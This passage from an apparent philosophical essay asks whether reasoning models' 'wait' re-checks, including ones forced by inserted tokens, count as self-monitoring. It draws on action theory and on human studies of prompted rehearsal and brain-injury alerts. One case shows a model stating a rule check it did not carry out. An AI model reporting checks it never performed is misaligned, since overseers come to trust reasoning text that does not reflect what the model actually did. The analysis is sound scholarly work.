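A more modest argument still holds. If inserting a word that carries no information about the problem can make a model write text that looks like noticing a mistake, then such text alone is weak evidence that the model had noticed anything before it began to re-check. This argument doesn't imply that models fail to monitor themselves, and it doesn't depend on whether self-monitoring has to be self-initiated.

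Once "Wait" is in the trace, the probabilities for the rest of the trace are the same whether the model generated the word or software inserted it. A reader who sees only the re-check therefore can't tell which of the two produced the word. For example, the model is equally likely to go on to propose re-reading the question in either case.

Levy and colleagues come closest to stating this version, although they argue from how tokens work, not from forced re-checks. They write that when a model produces "I need to reconsider this approach", the phrase may be "an encoding for something else" instead of genuine reflection. They illustrate this with a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead and subtract ten from each number before using it. Someone who took the output at face value would get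 every number wrong, but the program would still work correctly. "Wait" could similarly cue a model to make another attempt without expressing doubt about the last one.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about the word "aha". An intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote the word in the middle of a solution. A person may say "aha" to mark a sudden change in her state of mind. The paper argues that it is unwarranted to read a model's "aha" this way, because the model has no such internal state and its next computation differs from the last only by the one added token.

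That goes too far. The network carries over only the text, but it computes a rich internal state from that text every time, and this state could include a sign that the last step was wrong. The person at the whiteboard can spot a mistake within her ten seconds, write "Wait" and then forget everything, and she will still have written the word because she spotted the mistake. So how the network works doesn't settle whether a model writes "wait" or "aha" after detecting a mistake.

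The text can also be misleading in the other direction, by describing a check that never took effect. In the study by Weatherhead and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini had to find trick questions that were not already part of the Cognitive Reflection Test. It chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day and stated in its reasoning that the riddle was not in the test, although it is one of the standard items. After failing and reflecting, the model chose the same riddle again with the same justification. It mentioned the rule correctly both times, but anyone who took the mention as proof of a check would have been wrong.

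Researchers often rely on this kind of text. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) counts an output as self-reflection if it contains any of a list of words and phrases such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again". In outputs from DeepSeek-R1, "wait" accounted for about 97.2 percent of the instances found. A count like this fairly measures how often the model writes re-checking text, but the dispute is over whether it measures monitoring.

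Using another language model to judge the text may not help. Kou and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 60 sentences written before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent. By one model's labels, it fell from 26.0 to 12.9 percent. The other model's labels were close to the experts'.

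Knowing whether the re-check changed the answer doesn't help much either. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that reflections in reasoning models mostly confirm the first answer and seldom correct it. We would expect this pattern from a habit that runs regardless of errors, but also from a careful checker whose first answers are usually right.

### What would answer it

The evidential version is limited because forcing experiments show only that re-checking text can occur without prior detection. They don't measure how often this happens when nothing forces the text, and that frequency determines how strongly a spontaneous "wait" supports prior detection. Similarly, a smoke alarm's test button can set it off without smoke, so the sound alone doesn't prove there is smoke, but the alarm is still worth heeding if nobody has pressed the button.

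One way to find out is to compare how often the word comes up after errors and after sound steps, which is the likelihood ratio again. The comparison works best when the two texts are identical apart from the error, so that nothing else can account for a difference. Kou and colleagues built their test with planted arithmetic errors in this way. They also calculated a measure from signal detection theory,

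d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is how often the word follows an error, the false-alarm rate is how often it follows a sound step, and z converts a rate into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Unlike a plain count of "wait", d′ does not rise merely because a model writes the word more often everywhere. A blind trigger has a d′ of zero because its two rates are equal. For the word "wait" in OLMo-3, d′ was 0.77 before reinforcement learning and 1.29 after it.

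A score above zero would answer a critic who thinks the model writes "wait" purely out of habit, but it would not show how the network tells the two cases apart. An error might make the text look unlike the training data, and "wait" might tend to follow odd-looking text. One could reply that responding to oddness in one's own output is a crude form of error monitoring. It also matters that the errors were planted, because a model may detect a planted error more easily than one it gave enough probability to generate itself.

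Researchers could address this by looking inside the network just before "wait" appears. They would need to find an internal signal that distinguishes the model's own errors from sound steps, then suppress it and see whether the re-checks stop. If the model still wrote "wait" just as often in the same places, the signal would not be what started the re-checks. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) does the first part of this with probes, small classifiers that use the network's activations to estimate how confident the model is in an answer. On one set of exam questions, the model reconsidered in 59 percent of cases after a shift in that estimate and in 35 percent without one, but on GPQA Diamond the pattern was reversed.

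## Whether self-monitoring must be started and regulated by the system itself

The self-initiation condition was a premise of the argument from forced re-checks. Whether it is true depends on what makes an activity a system's own, which philosophers of action and mind have long debated. Most of them were writing about action rather than monitoring, and none about inserted words, but their theories have fairly definite implications for who must start an activity and who must regulate it.

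### Being the source of an activity

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), propose three conditions that separate agents from other things that move. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane. It must act according to its own goals or norms. It must also be an active source of its interactions with its environment, a condition they call interactional asymmetry.

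The last condition comes close to the self-initiation condition. One of their examples is a kitten warmed by its mother. The kitten isn't acting, because the mother is the source of the activity. A defender of the self-initiation condition could say that s1-32B was in the same position when the software made it recount the letters in "raspberry". But the mother supplies the warmth itself, whereas the software only triggered the recount and left s1-32B to do the counting, much as a mother might nudge her kitten awake and leave it to crawl to a warm spot.

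Barandiaran and colleagues also ask what makes an agent the source of an action, and they reject the answers that would best support the self-initiation condition. An agent need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. We also can't always identify the agent by measuring whether the system or its environment has more influence on events. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are in nearly the same physical situation for almost the whole drop, yet only the dive is an action.

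They settle on a weaker requirement, which they call modulation. In simplified form, it looks like this:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both, so the relation is symmetrical. The third equation introduces an asymmetry because the agent changes p, one of the conditions under which the two interact. The diver's leg muscles change p at the edge of the cliff, and gravity drives nearly all of the motion after that.

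The third equation needs to hold only for a limited time. An agent modulates the interaction at some moments and not at others, and in the extreme case it is "just capable of halting a coupling". So Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to start every episode it takes part in, and a cat that jumps at a loud noise is still an agent.

The remark about halting is a bigger problem for budget forcing than the remarks about sources. When the software blocks the end-of-thinking marker, it controls the interaction. If this disqualifies a forced re-check as self-monitoring, the reason is that the model could not stop, regardless of who supplied the word "Wait".

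Starting an activity isn't enough for agency either. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not count them as actions because they serve no norm of hers. They also exclude activity that depends on triggering an isolated mechanism inside the system. If a model wrote "wait" at regular intervals because of a habit learned in training, it would start its own re-checks much as a body starts a tremor.

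Barandiaran and Lola Almendros later applied the conditions to language models in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent, because it is not the product of its own activity and doesn't generate its own norms or goals. They also find that it only partly meets the asymmetry condition, because it is not the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the environment.

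These verdicts apply to the whole model, so if self-monitoring required autonomous agency, neither spontaneous nor forced re-checks would count as self-monitoring. But that requirement is doubtful. Monitoring, as Nelson and Narens describe it, requires information about one's own processing, and it isn't obvious why a system would have to produce its own boundary to get that information.

### Setting a thought going

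The philosopher Galen Strawson's view in *Mental ballistics* (2003) fits the self-initiation condition better. In *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Seli (2017) quotes Strawson's argument at length and disputes it.

According to Strawson, very little of our thinking is action. We can set our minds to a problem, concentrate on it and keep our attention from wandering. "Action, in thinking, really goes no further than this," Strawson writes. In Strawson's view, we then wait, and what comes to mind comes by itself.

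Seli illustrates the idea with long division. Suppose a woman wants to divide 1,216 by 8. She sets herself to do it, and it occurs to her that 8 goes into 12 once with 4 left over. She makes a little more effort and the next step occurs to her, and so on until she has the answer, 152. On Strawson's view, she made the efforts, but the numbers simply came to her.

If Strawson is right, an outsider who supplies "Wait" seems to take over the only active part of the re-check, leaving the model nothing to do but receive the result. The software started the recount, and the count of three then arrived the same way 152 did.

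This overstates the software's contribution, which was the single word "Wait". s1-32B itself proposed re-reading the question and then spelled out "raspberry" again, and both look more like setting oneself to a problem than a bare "Wait" does. Strawson's list of active contributions also includes "tuning, retuning, shepherding", which can happen throughout a train of thought. The word also doesn't guarantee a re-check. In Wu's experiments, two models often just repeated their previous response after a second "Wait".

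A defender of the self-initiation condition could reply that the proposal to re-read followed automatically from the inserted word. By that reasoning, the model would not actively start a re-check even when it writes "wait" unprompted, because that word would also follow automatically from the text before it.

If self-monitoring had to begin with an action in Strawson's narrow sense, much human self-monitoring would not qualify either. Strawson counts suddenly remembering that one has something to do, or being struck that something is true, among the thoughts that just happen to us. Doubts about our own work usually come to us this way. A man on his way to the station doesn't decide to wonder whether he locked the door, so his going back to check would not count as self-monitoring.

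Strawson's view also fails to support the condition for a deeper reason. Strawson holds that judging is not an action, and noticing that a total is wrong is a judgment. Monitoring therefore belongs to the part of thinking that nobody actively does. Strawson also says that our thoughts and judgments are no "less our own" for arising in this way. So if an outsider takes over the action in a re-check, the monitoring is still the system's own.

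Seli thinks Strawson is wrong about which parts of thinking are actions. Strawson argues that we don't control what we come to think, because we can bring it about only "by doing something else", such as concentrating. Seli replies that this standard is unreasonable, and that we lack such direct control even over the efforts that Strawson counts as actions. Seli adds that control can't require knowing in advance exactly what we will think, because then we wouldn't need to think. If Seli is right, the woman is acting when she works out 152 as well as when she begins, so whoever carries out a re-check performs most of the action involved.

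Strawson relies partly on how thinking feels, and Seli cites experiments in which feelings of agency were easy to manipulate. In one of them, by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, two people jointly moved a cursor on a screen showing about 50 objects. One secretly worked for the experimenters and forced some of the stops. The other heard the name of the object through headphones 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before a forced stop, or one second after it. The shorter the time between the name and the stop, the more these participants rated the stop as intended.

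People can believe that they started something that somebody else started. Similarly, s1-32B's final response didn't mention the insertion. Asking a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether it meets the self-initiation condition.

### Guidance and the coasting driver

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt rejects the standard theory of action, on which a movement is an action if the person's own reasons caused it. He argues that it is a mistake to consider how a movement began at all when deciding whether it is an action. Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* sets out the argument and quotes it at length.

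The standard theory has a problem with accidents. In an example by Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His own wish caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go intentionally, because he had no control over the movement.

Frankfurt argues instead that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it happens. Actions have causes, but no particular kind of causal history makes something an action. A person can also guide a movement without doing anything. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill. She is satisfied with its speed and direction, so she never touches the controls. The car is still moving under her guidance, because she is prepared to intervene and able to do so more or less effectively.

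The guidance does have to be the agent's own. In Frankfurt's example, as Carter recounts it, our pupils widen as the light fades, and this adjustment is purposive, but the person does not guide it. Frankfurt does allow that animals can guide their movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a spider that directly controls its legs as it walks across a table. It is hard to say exactly what the spider has that the pupil lacks. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* draws on psychological research to explain what it is for an individual to guide something.

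On Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter that the software started the recount. What matters is whether s1-32B guided it from then on.

Di Nucci discusses a very similar intervention, drawn from another of Frankfurt's thought experiments. In it, a man called Black wants Jones to kill Smith and is ready to interfere if Jones is about to decide against it. Suppose Jones is driving and about to miss the exit Black wants him to take. Black grabs the wheel just long enough to point the car toward the exit, then lets Jones drive on. It seems natural to say that Jones is still driving.

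Di Nucci doubts that Black could stop interfering after the first tug. Jones was going another way, so he would presumably turn back as soon as he had the wheel. Black would have to keep interfering, which amounts to taking over, and then Jones would no longer be acting. But Di Nucci accepts that if Black only watches after the first tug and Jones drives on, Jones is acting and is responsible for what he does.

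Budget forcing avoids Di Nucci's difficulty because the software does not steer the model toward a particular answer. It intervenes in the same way whether the model's answer is right or wrong. After a single intervention, the model controls the reasoning that follows. If the software intervenes every time the model tries to stop, it comes closer to taking control, but only of when the model stops.

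### Whether the model guides the re-check and its ending

Frankfurt's definition of purposive behavior has two parts, and each suggests something to look for in a model. The first is that the behavior's course adjusts to compensate for anything that would otherwise interfere with it, which researchers can test by introducing interference.

Several experiments gave a rough test of guidance by planting an error and seeing whether the model corrected it. OLMo-3 often responded to a planted slip by writing "wait", while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct left uncorrected nearly all of the grade-school errors that Tsui planted in its reply. Guidance evidently varies a lot between models. But these errors were in the first attempt. To test guidance of a forced re-check, researchers would have to plant the error after "Wait", for instance by dropping a letter from s1-32B's second spelling of "raspberry", and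 see whether the model put it back.

The second part of the definition requires that whatever explains the disturbance not also explain the adjustment. Suppose a car drifts left because the road slopes that way, then moves right because the driver turns the wheel. The drift and the return have different explanations. If the car instead moves right because the road now slopes to the right, the road explains both movements, and nobody needs to have guided the car.

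A reasoning model's mistake and its correction both come from the same network predicting the next token. If that is all we can say, the correction looks like the movement of a car rolling downhill without a driver's guidance. It looks more like the driver's doing if some part of the network keeps track of how the work is going and changes what comes next. Guidance in Frankfurt's sense therefore requires something much like Nelson and Narens's meta-level. A correction prompted by an outsider's "Wait" doesn't show whether the model has one.

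Budget forcing does interfere with guidance when it prevents the model from stopping. The coasting driver is in control partly because she can brake, and a reasoning model similarly stops by producing an end-of-thinking marker. While the software keeps blocking that marker, the model may guide what it checks and how, but it can't decide how long to keep checking. After the last block, it can stop on its own again.

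When a model answers a second or third "Wait" by repeating its last response, it may be ending the check itself, even though it keeps producing tokens. It may instead be stuck in a loop. The text looks the same either way. Comparing re-checks of right and wrong answers to the same problem would help distinguish the two. If the model regulates when a re-check ends, its re-checks should tend to go on longer when the answer is wrong.

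Frankfurt's view has an awkward consequence for experiments that leave the forcing switched on. Di Nucci suggests in a footnote that Black takes part in what Jones does even if Black never intervenes, because he still could. By the same reasoning, software set to block the end-of-thinking marker helps guide the trace even before it has blocked anything. A re-check that the model began on its own would then be partly guided from outside, although nobody had inserted a word.

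The coasting driver also has to watch the road. If she were asleep, the car might take the same path, but she couldn't correct it. Being on standby therefore depends on continuous monitoring, which a later re-check can't replace.

### Evaluation as part of a mental act

Frankfurt wrote about bodily movements, but Joëlle Proust, in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), extends the idea of control to thinking and treats metacognition as part of controlling one's own mental acts. Before trying to recall a name, a person has a sense of whether she is likely to succeed, which affects whether she tries. When a name comes to mind, her sense of whether it is right affects whether she accepts it or tries again. She can do this without forming any thought about her own mind. Ji and colleagues cite Proust when they separate metacognition from conscious introspection.

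On this account, evaluation is part of the act of remembering and doesn't need to be started separately. Someone else can prompt the act. For example, a quizmaster asks for the capital of Australia, and a contestant thinks of Sydney, feels that something about it is wrong, and tries again. The feeling and the second try are her own, even though the quizmaster's question prompted her to remember.

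Regulation is different, because a feeling that could not affect whether she tried again would not help to control anything. Similarly, Ji and colleagues say that when a model goes over its work repeatedly, another pass contributes to self-governance if it changes the model's estimate of what remains to be done. Otherwise, they say, it is only resampling or rewriting. The raspberry recount seems to meet this condition, because the second spelling showed that the old answer needed correcting. A pass that only copies the previous response does not. Both judgments would be the same whoever ordered the extra pass.

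On Proust's account, s1-32B does fall short in one respect. A sense of whether its count was right should have come with the first answer, and nothing in the trace suggests that it did. The model evaluated its answer late, when prompted by the inserted "Wait". But a quiz contestant who doubts her answer only after the quizmaster raises an eyebrow is still evaluating it herself, even if she should have done so sooner.

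### Information that can guide behavior

François Kammerer and Keith Frankish (2023) give an even less demanding definition, this time of introspection. A system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its ongoing behavior. It need not represent them as mental states or be conscious. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova calls this definition and a related one by Comsa and Shanahan (2025) the "lightweight account".

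Kammerer and Frankish don't specify what has to trigger the process, so a forced re-check could meet their definition as easily as a spontaneous one. It is less clear whether the raspberry recount meets it, because the model spelled out a word again and compared two numbers in its text. Kammerer and Frankish exclude a scientist who works out her own mental states from brain images or records of her behavior. A model that learns about its reasoning by reading its own trace might be excluded for the same reason.

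Zakharova makes much the same point about an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan, who asked a model to write something and then estimate its own temperature setting. The model often correctly identified a low setting. Zakharova compares this to asking a person to write a paragraph about elephants and then judge from the text whether its author was anxious or confident. The person might well get it right, but could do the same with a stranger's paragraph. Models detect changes to another model's reasoning trace about as well as changes to their own, which suggests that this worry applies to reasoning traces too.

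Zakharova's main objection to the lightweight account is that it counts too many things as introspection. The immune system monitors the body and responds to what it finds. In a house with a smart heating system, thermostats in every room exchange readings, adjust the temperature and send updates to the owner's phone. Neither system introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that the thermostats don't track mental states. Zakharova replies that on their definition a system need not represent mental states as mental, so a system that tracks them could use exactly the same mechanism as one that doesn't. If the thermostats' readings happened to correlate closely with the owner's moods, then on this definition she could introspect by looking at her phone.

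Kammerer and Frankish can partly answer the phone example, since looking at a phone is a lot like the scientist looking at her brain images. But the immune system and heating examples are harder to dismiss, and Zakharova is right that the definition needs something more to pick out introspection.

Self-initiation can't be what the lightweight account is missing. Requiring it would not exclude the immune system or the thermostats, which already begin and regulate their own activity, but it would exclude the contestant who reconsidered because the quizmaster raised an eyebrow.

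Zakharova sets two other requirements for genuine introspection. The first is that the subject can't be mistaken about whose state it is introspecting. A person who feels hungry may misread the feeling, but she can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is hers or somebody else's. A model that judges itself from text, however, can be wrong about whose text it is. The second is that the subject must persist while the introspection goes on. Zakharova argues that a language model has only a written record that it reads again at every step.

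Both requirements would disqualify forced and spontaneous re-checks equally, because the model works from the same text in both cases. They also concern introspection, and Zakharova allows that systems without introspection engage in "functional self-monitoring". Accepting the whole argument therefore doesn't require denying that a model monitors its own processing.

The point about persistence does raise a problem for the self-initiation condition, which presupposes that whatever starts a check also carries it out. Between the two counts of "raspberry", only the network's fixed parameters and the text had to carry over. That is probably enough continuity for a system, even if it is not enough for a subject. But the software inserted "Wait" into that same text, so it is not obvious that the insertion came from outside the system.

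### Where the system ends

The problem becomes more pressing when a program reads the model's uncertainty and inserts "Wait" whenever it is high. The program, rather than the model, starts the re-check. But perhaps the model and the program together make up a system that monitors itself.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers defend this sort of move in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas most people would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should call a process outside the head cognitive if we would call it cognitive inside the head. They count the notebook as part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there.

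The uncertainty-reading program passes a test of this kind quite well. If some of the network's own components had read the same uncertainty and made "wait" more likely, we would have said that the model did it. The program can run continuously alongside the model, and the model accepts its contribution even more readily than Otto accepts his notes, since nothing distinguishes an inserted token from one of the model's own. One difference is that Otto decides when to open his notebook, whereas the program steps in when it detects that the model is uncertain, without the model having to consult it.

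If everything outside the network counts as external, then the source of every "wait" is partly external, even when nobody would call it forced, because separate software picks each token. A defender of the self-initiation condition can avoid this only by counting the token-picking software as part of the system. It is then hard to explain why a second small program that also runs at every step must stay outside.

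Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, so they would object to drawing its boundaries for our own convenience. They note that we can call a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp a "workplace", but only our interest in these things holds them together. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that this approach, unlike one based on intentions, can show that some systems made up of people and machines are autonomous agents. The model and the program together don't look like a good candidate, since an engineer joined them and could separate them by deleting a few lines of code, although an engineer also decided where the model itself begins and ends.

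Psychologists offer a way to describe externally triggered re-checking that keeps monitoring and control separate. Shea, Frith and colleagues (2014) distinguish two systems of metacognition. The implicit system occurs in many animals and controls processes within a single agent. The explicit system, which is probably unique to humans, lets several agents coordinate. When people say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful", their partners can act on it. Suppose two people are counting birds on a lake. One says she isn't sure of her total, and the other suggests that she count again. She did the monitoring and he did some of the controlling, which benefits the pair.

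On this account, monitoring that leads to control through somebody else isn't defective, because explicit metacognition exists partly for that purpose. But it doesn't follow that either partner did both the monitoring and the regulating. The bird-counter monitored her own count and the pair regulated it, whether or not the pair has a mind. The program gets less from the model than the bird-counter's partner got from her, because the model's uncertainty isn't stated. The program reads it from the token probabilities, much as a partner might notice her hesitating.

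The obvious reply to all this is that a fixed rule adds no information about errors. This is correct, and we can state it exactly. Let E stand for whether the answer is wrong, U for the measured uncertainty and T for whether the trigger fires. If the rule looks only at U, then

I(E; T) ≤ I(E; U),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells us about another. The rule can pass on what the uncertainty reveals about errors, or lose some of it, but it can't add any.

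A system's uncertainty may carry only a little information about whether its answer is wrong. In the study by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 80.3 percent of first answers to math problems were wrong in the most uncertain fifth of attempts, compared with 64.1 percent in the rest. Before we know which group an answer belongs to, our uncertainty about whether it is wrong is about 0.91 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). Learning the group removes about 0.015 bits, or less than 2 percent of that uncertainty.

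The reply doesn't settle the matter for state-gated triggers, because it leaves out what the program contributes. Any information about errors that such a trigger uses comes from the model, so in that sense the monitoring is the model's. But when left to itself, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's smallest model was less likely to change course on a math problem when its uncertainty was high. It had a weak sign of trouble that it apparently didn't use to decide when to reconsider, and the program would use that sign. If monitoring has to be available for control, as Ji and colleagues maintain, then the program and model together may monitor themselves in a way that the model alone does not, even though the program adds no information about errors beyond what the model's own probabilities contain.

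Ji and colleagues accept this. They allow a system's monitoring and control to be spread across separate verifiers, memory stores and the software that runs the model, provided that the larger procedure interprets the signals and acts on them. But almost any supervised activity then counts as self-monitoring if we draw the system's boundary widely enough. For example, a publishing house monitors itself in this sense whenever one of its editors sends a page back to the proofreader, even though the editor is checking someone else's work.

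Widening the system's boundary does less to make budget forcing a case of self-monitoring. If we count the software that blocks the end-of-thinking marker as part of the system, the raspberry recount becomes self-started. But the software would have inserted the same word after a correct count, so the larger system had no more evidence against its answer than s1-32B had alone.

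## People who check only when prompted

Psychologists have studied real people who do something well when prompted but seldom start it themselves. A defender of the self-initiation condition who might dismiss the proofreader and the quiz contestant as invented can't say the same of these people. If an outside prompt prevents a language model's check from being self-monitoring, it should also prevent these people's prompted checks from being self-monitoring.

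### Children who rehearse when told to

A child can remember a row of pictures more easily by repeating their names. In 1966, Flavell, Beach and Chinsky tested whether children do this when nobody suggests it. *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)* (Elliott, Morey and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment and reports the results of repeating it in 17 laboratories.

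An experimenter pointed to some of seven pictures, including an apple, a comb and an owl, at a rate of one every two seconds. The child then had to point to the same pictures in the same order, either at once or after 15 seconds. During the wait, the child wore a "space helmet" with its visor down, so that an experimenter trained in lip-reading could watch the child's mouth without awkwardness. The task never required speech, and the experimenters took great care not to encourage it.

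Eighteen of the 20 five-year-olds never named a picture in six trials, compared with 8 of the 20 seven-year-olds and 3 of the 20 ten-year-olds. Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell found a similar pattern the following year in a study of 89 children.

The thesis *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children* gives two possible explanations for the youngest children's silence. A child with a mediational deficiency gets less help from the names than an older child would, even if she says them at the right moment. A child with a production deficiency could use the names but doesn't produce them on her own. Persuading silent children to rehearse can distinguish the two. The preschool children in the thesis rehearsed when encouraged, and rehearsing during a period set aside for it improved their recall, which suggests that their silence was at least partly due to a production deficiency.

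Telling children to speak at certain moments can also lead them to speak at others. At the end of the original experiment, the children had to name the pictures aloud while the experimenter pointed and again while they answered. They then seemed more likely to speak during the wait in between, which the instruction didn't cover. Elliott and colleagues observed the same tendency.

Their replication also suggests that the original study made young children look too passive. Only 53 of the 220 five-year-olds never named a picture. Some of the difference arises because the children had 16 trials instead of six. A child who names the pictures on one trial in ten has a 53 percent chance of staying silent through six trials, but only a 19 percent chance through 16. But 40 percent of the five-year-olds in the replication spoke on at least half of their trials, compared with 5 percent in the original.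 Evidently, production deficiency at this age either was less common in 1966 than it seemed or has become less common since.

Children who rehearse only when told to provide a test of the general idea that an activity changes its nature when somebody else starts it. A child who whispers "apple, comb, owl" because an adult told her to is rehearsing, and psychologists describe her that way. Rehearsal is a way of remembering, not monitoring, so this doesn't settle whether prompted checking counts as self-monitoring, but anyone who thinks monitoring differs from rehearsal in this respect has to explain why.

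The word "self-monitoring" doesn't settle whether people must start the checking themselves. "Self" can refer to the thing monitored rather than to whoever started the monitoring. Similarly, a painter who paints her own face because a museum commissioned it has still painted a self-portrait. But in some "self" words the prefix does refer to who started the act, as with a self-invited guest, who must have done the inviting.

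The two deficiencies also help describe language models. A model that corrects its mistake once "Wait" appears, but would otherwise have stopped, has something like a production deficiency, as do the models with a large self-correction blind spot. A model that announces a re-check and then repeats its last response has something closer to a mediational deficiency, because it produces the words without benefiting from them.

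### Alerts with no content

The closest human parallel to an inserted "Wait" comes from the treatment of brain injuries. Damage to the front of the brain can impair executive function, the abilities people use to plan, keep a goal in mind and switch between tasks. Some patients remember what they meant to do but don't do it, which psychologists call goal neglect.

Manly, Hawkins and colleagues (2002), in *Rehabilitation of executive function*, gave ten patients the Hotel test. The patients had 15 minutes to do some of each of five tasks, which would have taken more than an hour to complete. To do well, they had to watch the time and keep switching tasks. Without help, they did significantly worse than healthy volunteers of similar age and IQ, often because they stayed too long on one task.

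In another condition, brief tones interrupted the patients at random intervals as a cue to think about their overall goal. Their performance improved significantly, and on important measures they no longer differed significantly from the volunteers, though with ten patients a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The patients must have understood and remembered the instructions all along, since the tones contained no information about the five tasks.

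*A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring*, by Gracey, Fish and colleagues, summarizes a 2007 experiment in which Fish and colleagues tested the idea in everyday life. Twenty people with brain injuries had to phone a voicemail service at four set times a day for ten days. They first learned to connect the word "STOP!" with pausing to review what they intended to do. On five randomly chosen days, they received eight text messages containing only that word. No message came within an hour of a set time, so none could serve as a reminder that a call was due. On the days with messages, they made more of their calls and made them closer to the set times.

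These alerts are blind triggers, like the "Wait" in budget forcing, because they come at random moments whether or not the patient has neglected anything. "STOP!" worked because the participants had learned what to do when they saw it. "Wait" seems to work in much the same way, except that models picked up the association from their training text rather than from an explanation.

### What the alert replaces

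Manly and colleagues describe the tones as outside support for one aspect of executive function, which lets patients use other skills that may be fairly intact. Fish and colleagues suggested that the messages led people to monitor their goals more often, perhaps making up for underactive attention networks in the brain. In a brain-imaging study that Gracey and colleagues cite, alerts didn't improve performance on a test of sustained attention but did reduce activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex. The researchers inferred that participants had relied partly on the alerts to keep the task in mind.

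On all these accounts, the alert replaces whatever would normally interrupt a person and remind her of her goal, but she still does the review that follows. Random tones carry no information about which of the five tasks a patient has neglected, so she has to work that out herself and decide what to do about it.

When a patient hears a tone, realizes that she has spent nine minutes on one task and moves to the next, she has obtained information about how she is doing and used it to change what she was doing. By the definitions taken from Nelson and Narens, she has monitored and controlled her own activity. The switch is also her own action on Frankfurt's view that guidance makes an action one's own. A strict self-initiation condition implies that she didn't monitor herself, because the tone prompted the check.

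These patients need tones because they are bad at monitoring themselves, as a defender of the self-initiation condition could point out. But that describes their general tendencies, and a patient who is poor at self-monitoring can still have monitored herself just after the tone. Similarly, a man who is bad at keeping in touch with his mother may call her when his sister reminds him. Self-initiation is a sensible thing to look for when we ask whether someone is a good self-monitor, but it doesn't follow that each episode of monitoring has to start without help.

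The parallel with budget forcing is imperfect. The patient knows that the tone came from outside and can ignore it, while nothing in a reasoning trace marks "Wait" as an insertion. Her review can also have lasting effects. In the phone experiment, a message had to help with a call at least an hour later, so the participant must have retained something from the review. A re-check that software forces on one question has no effect on the next, since the model starts again from a new text.

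### How much the alerts help

The later trial by Gracey and colleagues shows that the benefit is smaller and less certain than the early experiments suggested. They randomly assigned 74 people with brain injuries to an alert program or a comparison program. The alert group had two training sessions in managing goals, then received eight "STOP" messages at random times each working day. The comparison group spent sessions of the same length learning about brain injury and playing Tetris, then received eight messages a day with an instruction to ignore them. After three weeks, the comparison group switched to the alert program, and the alert group stopped receiving messages.

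Among the participants who completed the trial, people achieved 3.7 percentage points more of their daily intentions with the alerts than without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 7.4. The gain on a phone-call task like the one in the earlier experiment was 7 points. But when the researchers compared everyone in the two groups after the first three weeks, including people who later dropped out, the difference in daily intentions was one point and could easily have been chance. (They had not recruited enough people to detect a modest difference that way.)

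The benefit was detectable only while participants were receiving the messages. They also did no better on tests of executive function, which they took without alerts. Gracey and colleagues conclude that the program helped people work around their difficulties rather than reduce them. In other words, it didn't noticeably strengthen their tendency to start reviews themselves. However, the decline after the messages stopped could also be explained by the longer time since the training.

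A more tentative analysis found that the effect of the alerts on phone calls depended on the type of injury. People with traumatic brain injuries benefited, but a small group with injuries other than trauma or stroke seemed to do worse with the alerts. Blind triggers therefore don't help all people, just as they don't help all models.

### Judging your own argument as a stranger's

The patients in the alert studies at least knew they were reviewing their own activity. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) got people to check their own work without knowing it was theirs.

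Researchers gave 237 people five logic problems online. For each, participants chose one of five conclusions and explained why it followed. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answer. For one problem, the researchers misled participants by telling them they had given a different answer and presenting their real answer and explanation as somebody else's.

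Afterward, 53 percent said they had noticed a switch. The main results concern 108 people who hadn't. Of these, 60 rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. People who had argued for an invalid answer were more likely to reject their own argument (42 of 64, or 66 percent) than people who had argued for a valid one (18 of 44, or 41 percent). A second experiment with 174 people gave similar figures, 69 and 43 percent.

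The second experiment also tested what happened when people knew that the answer was theirs. Participants gave a quick answer, wrote an argument for it, and could then change it. They changed 17 percent of their invalid answers and 13 percent of their valid ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Being asked to justify an answer therefore did almost nothing to help people tell whether it was valid, though they could tell to some extent when they thought the answer was a stranger's.

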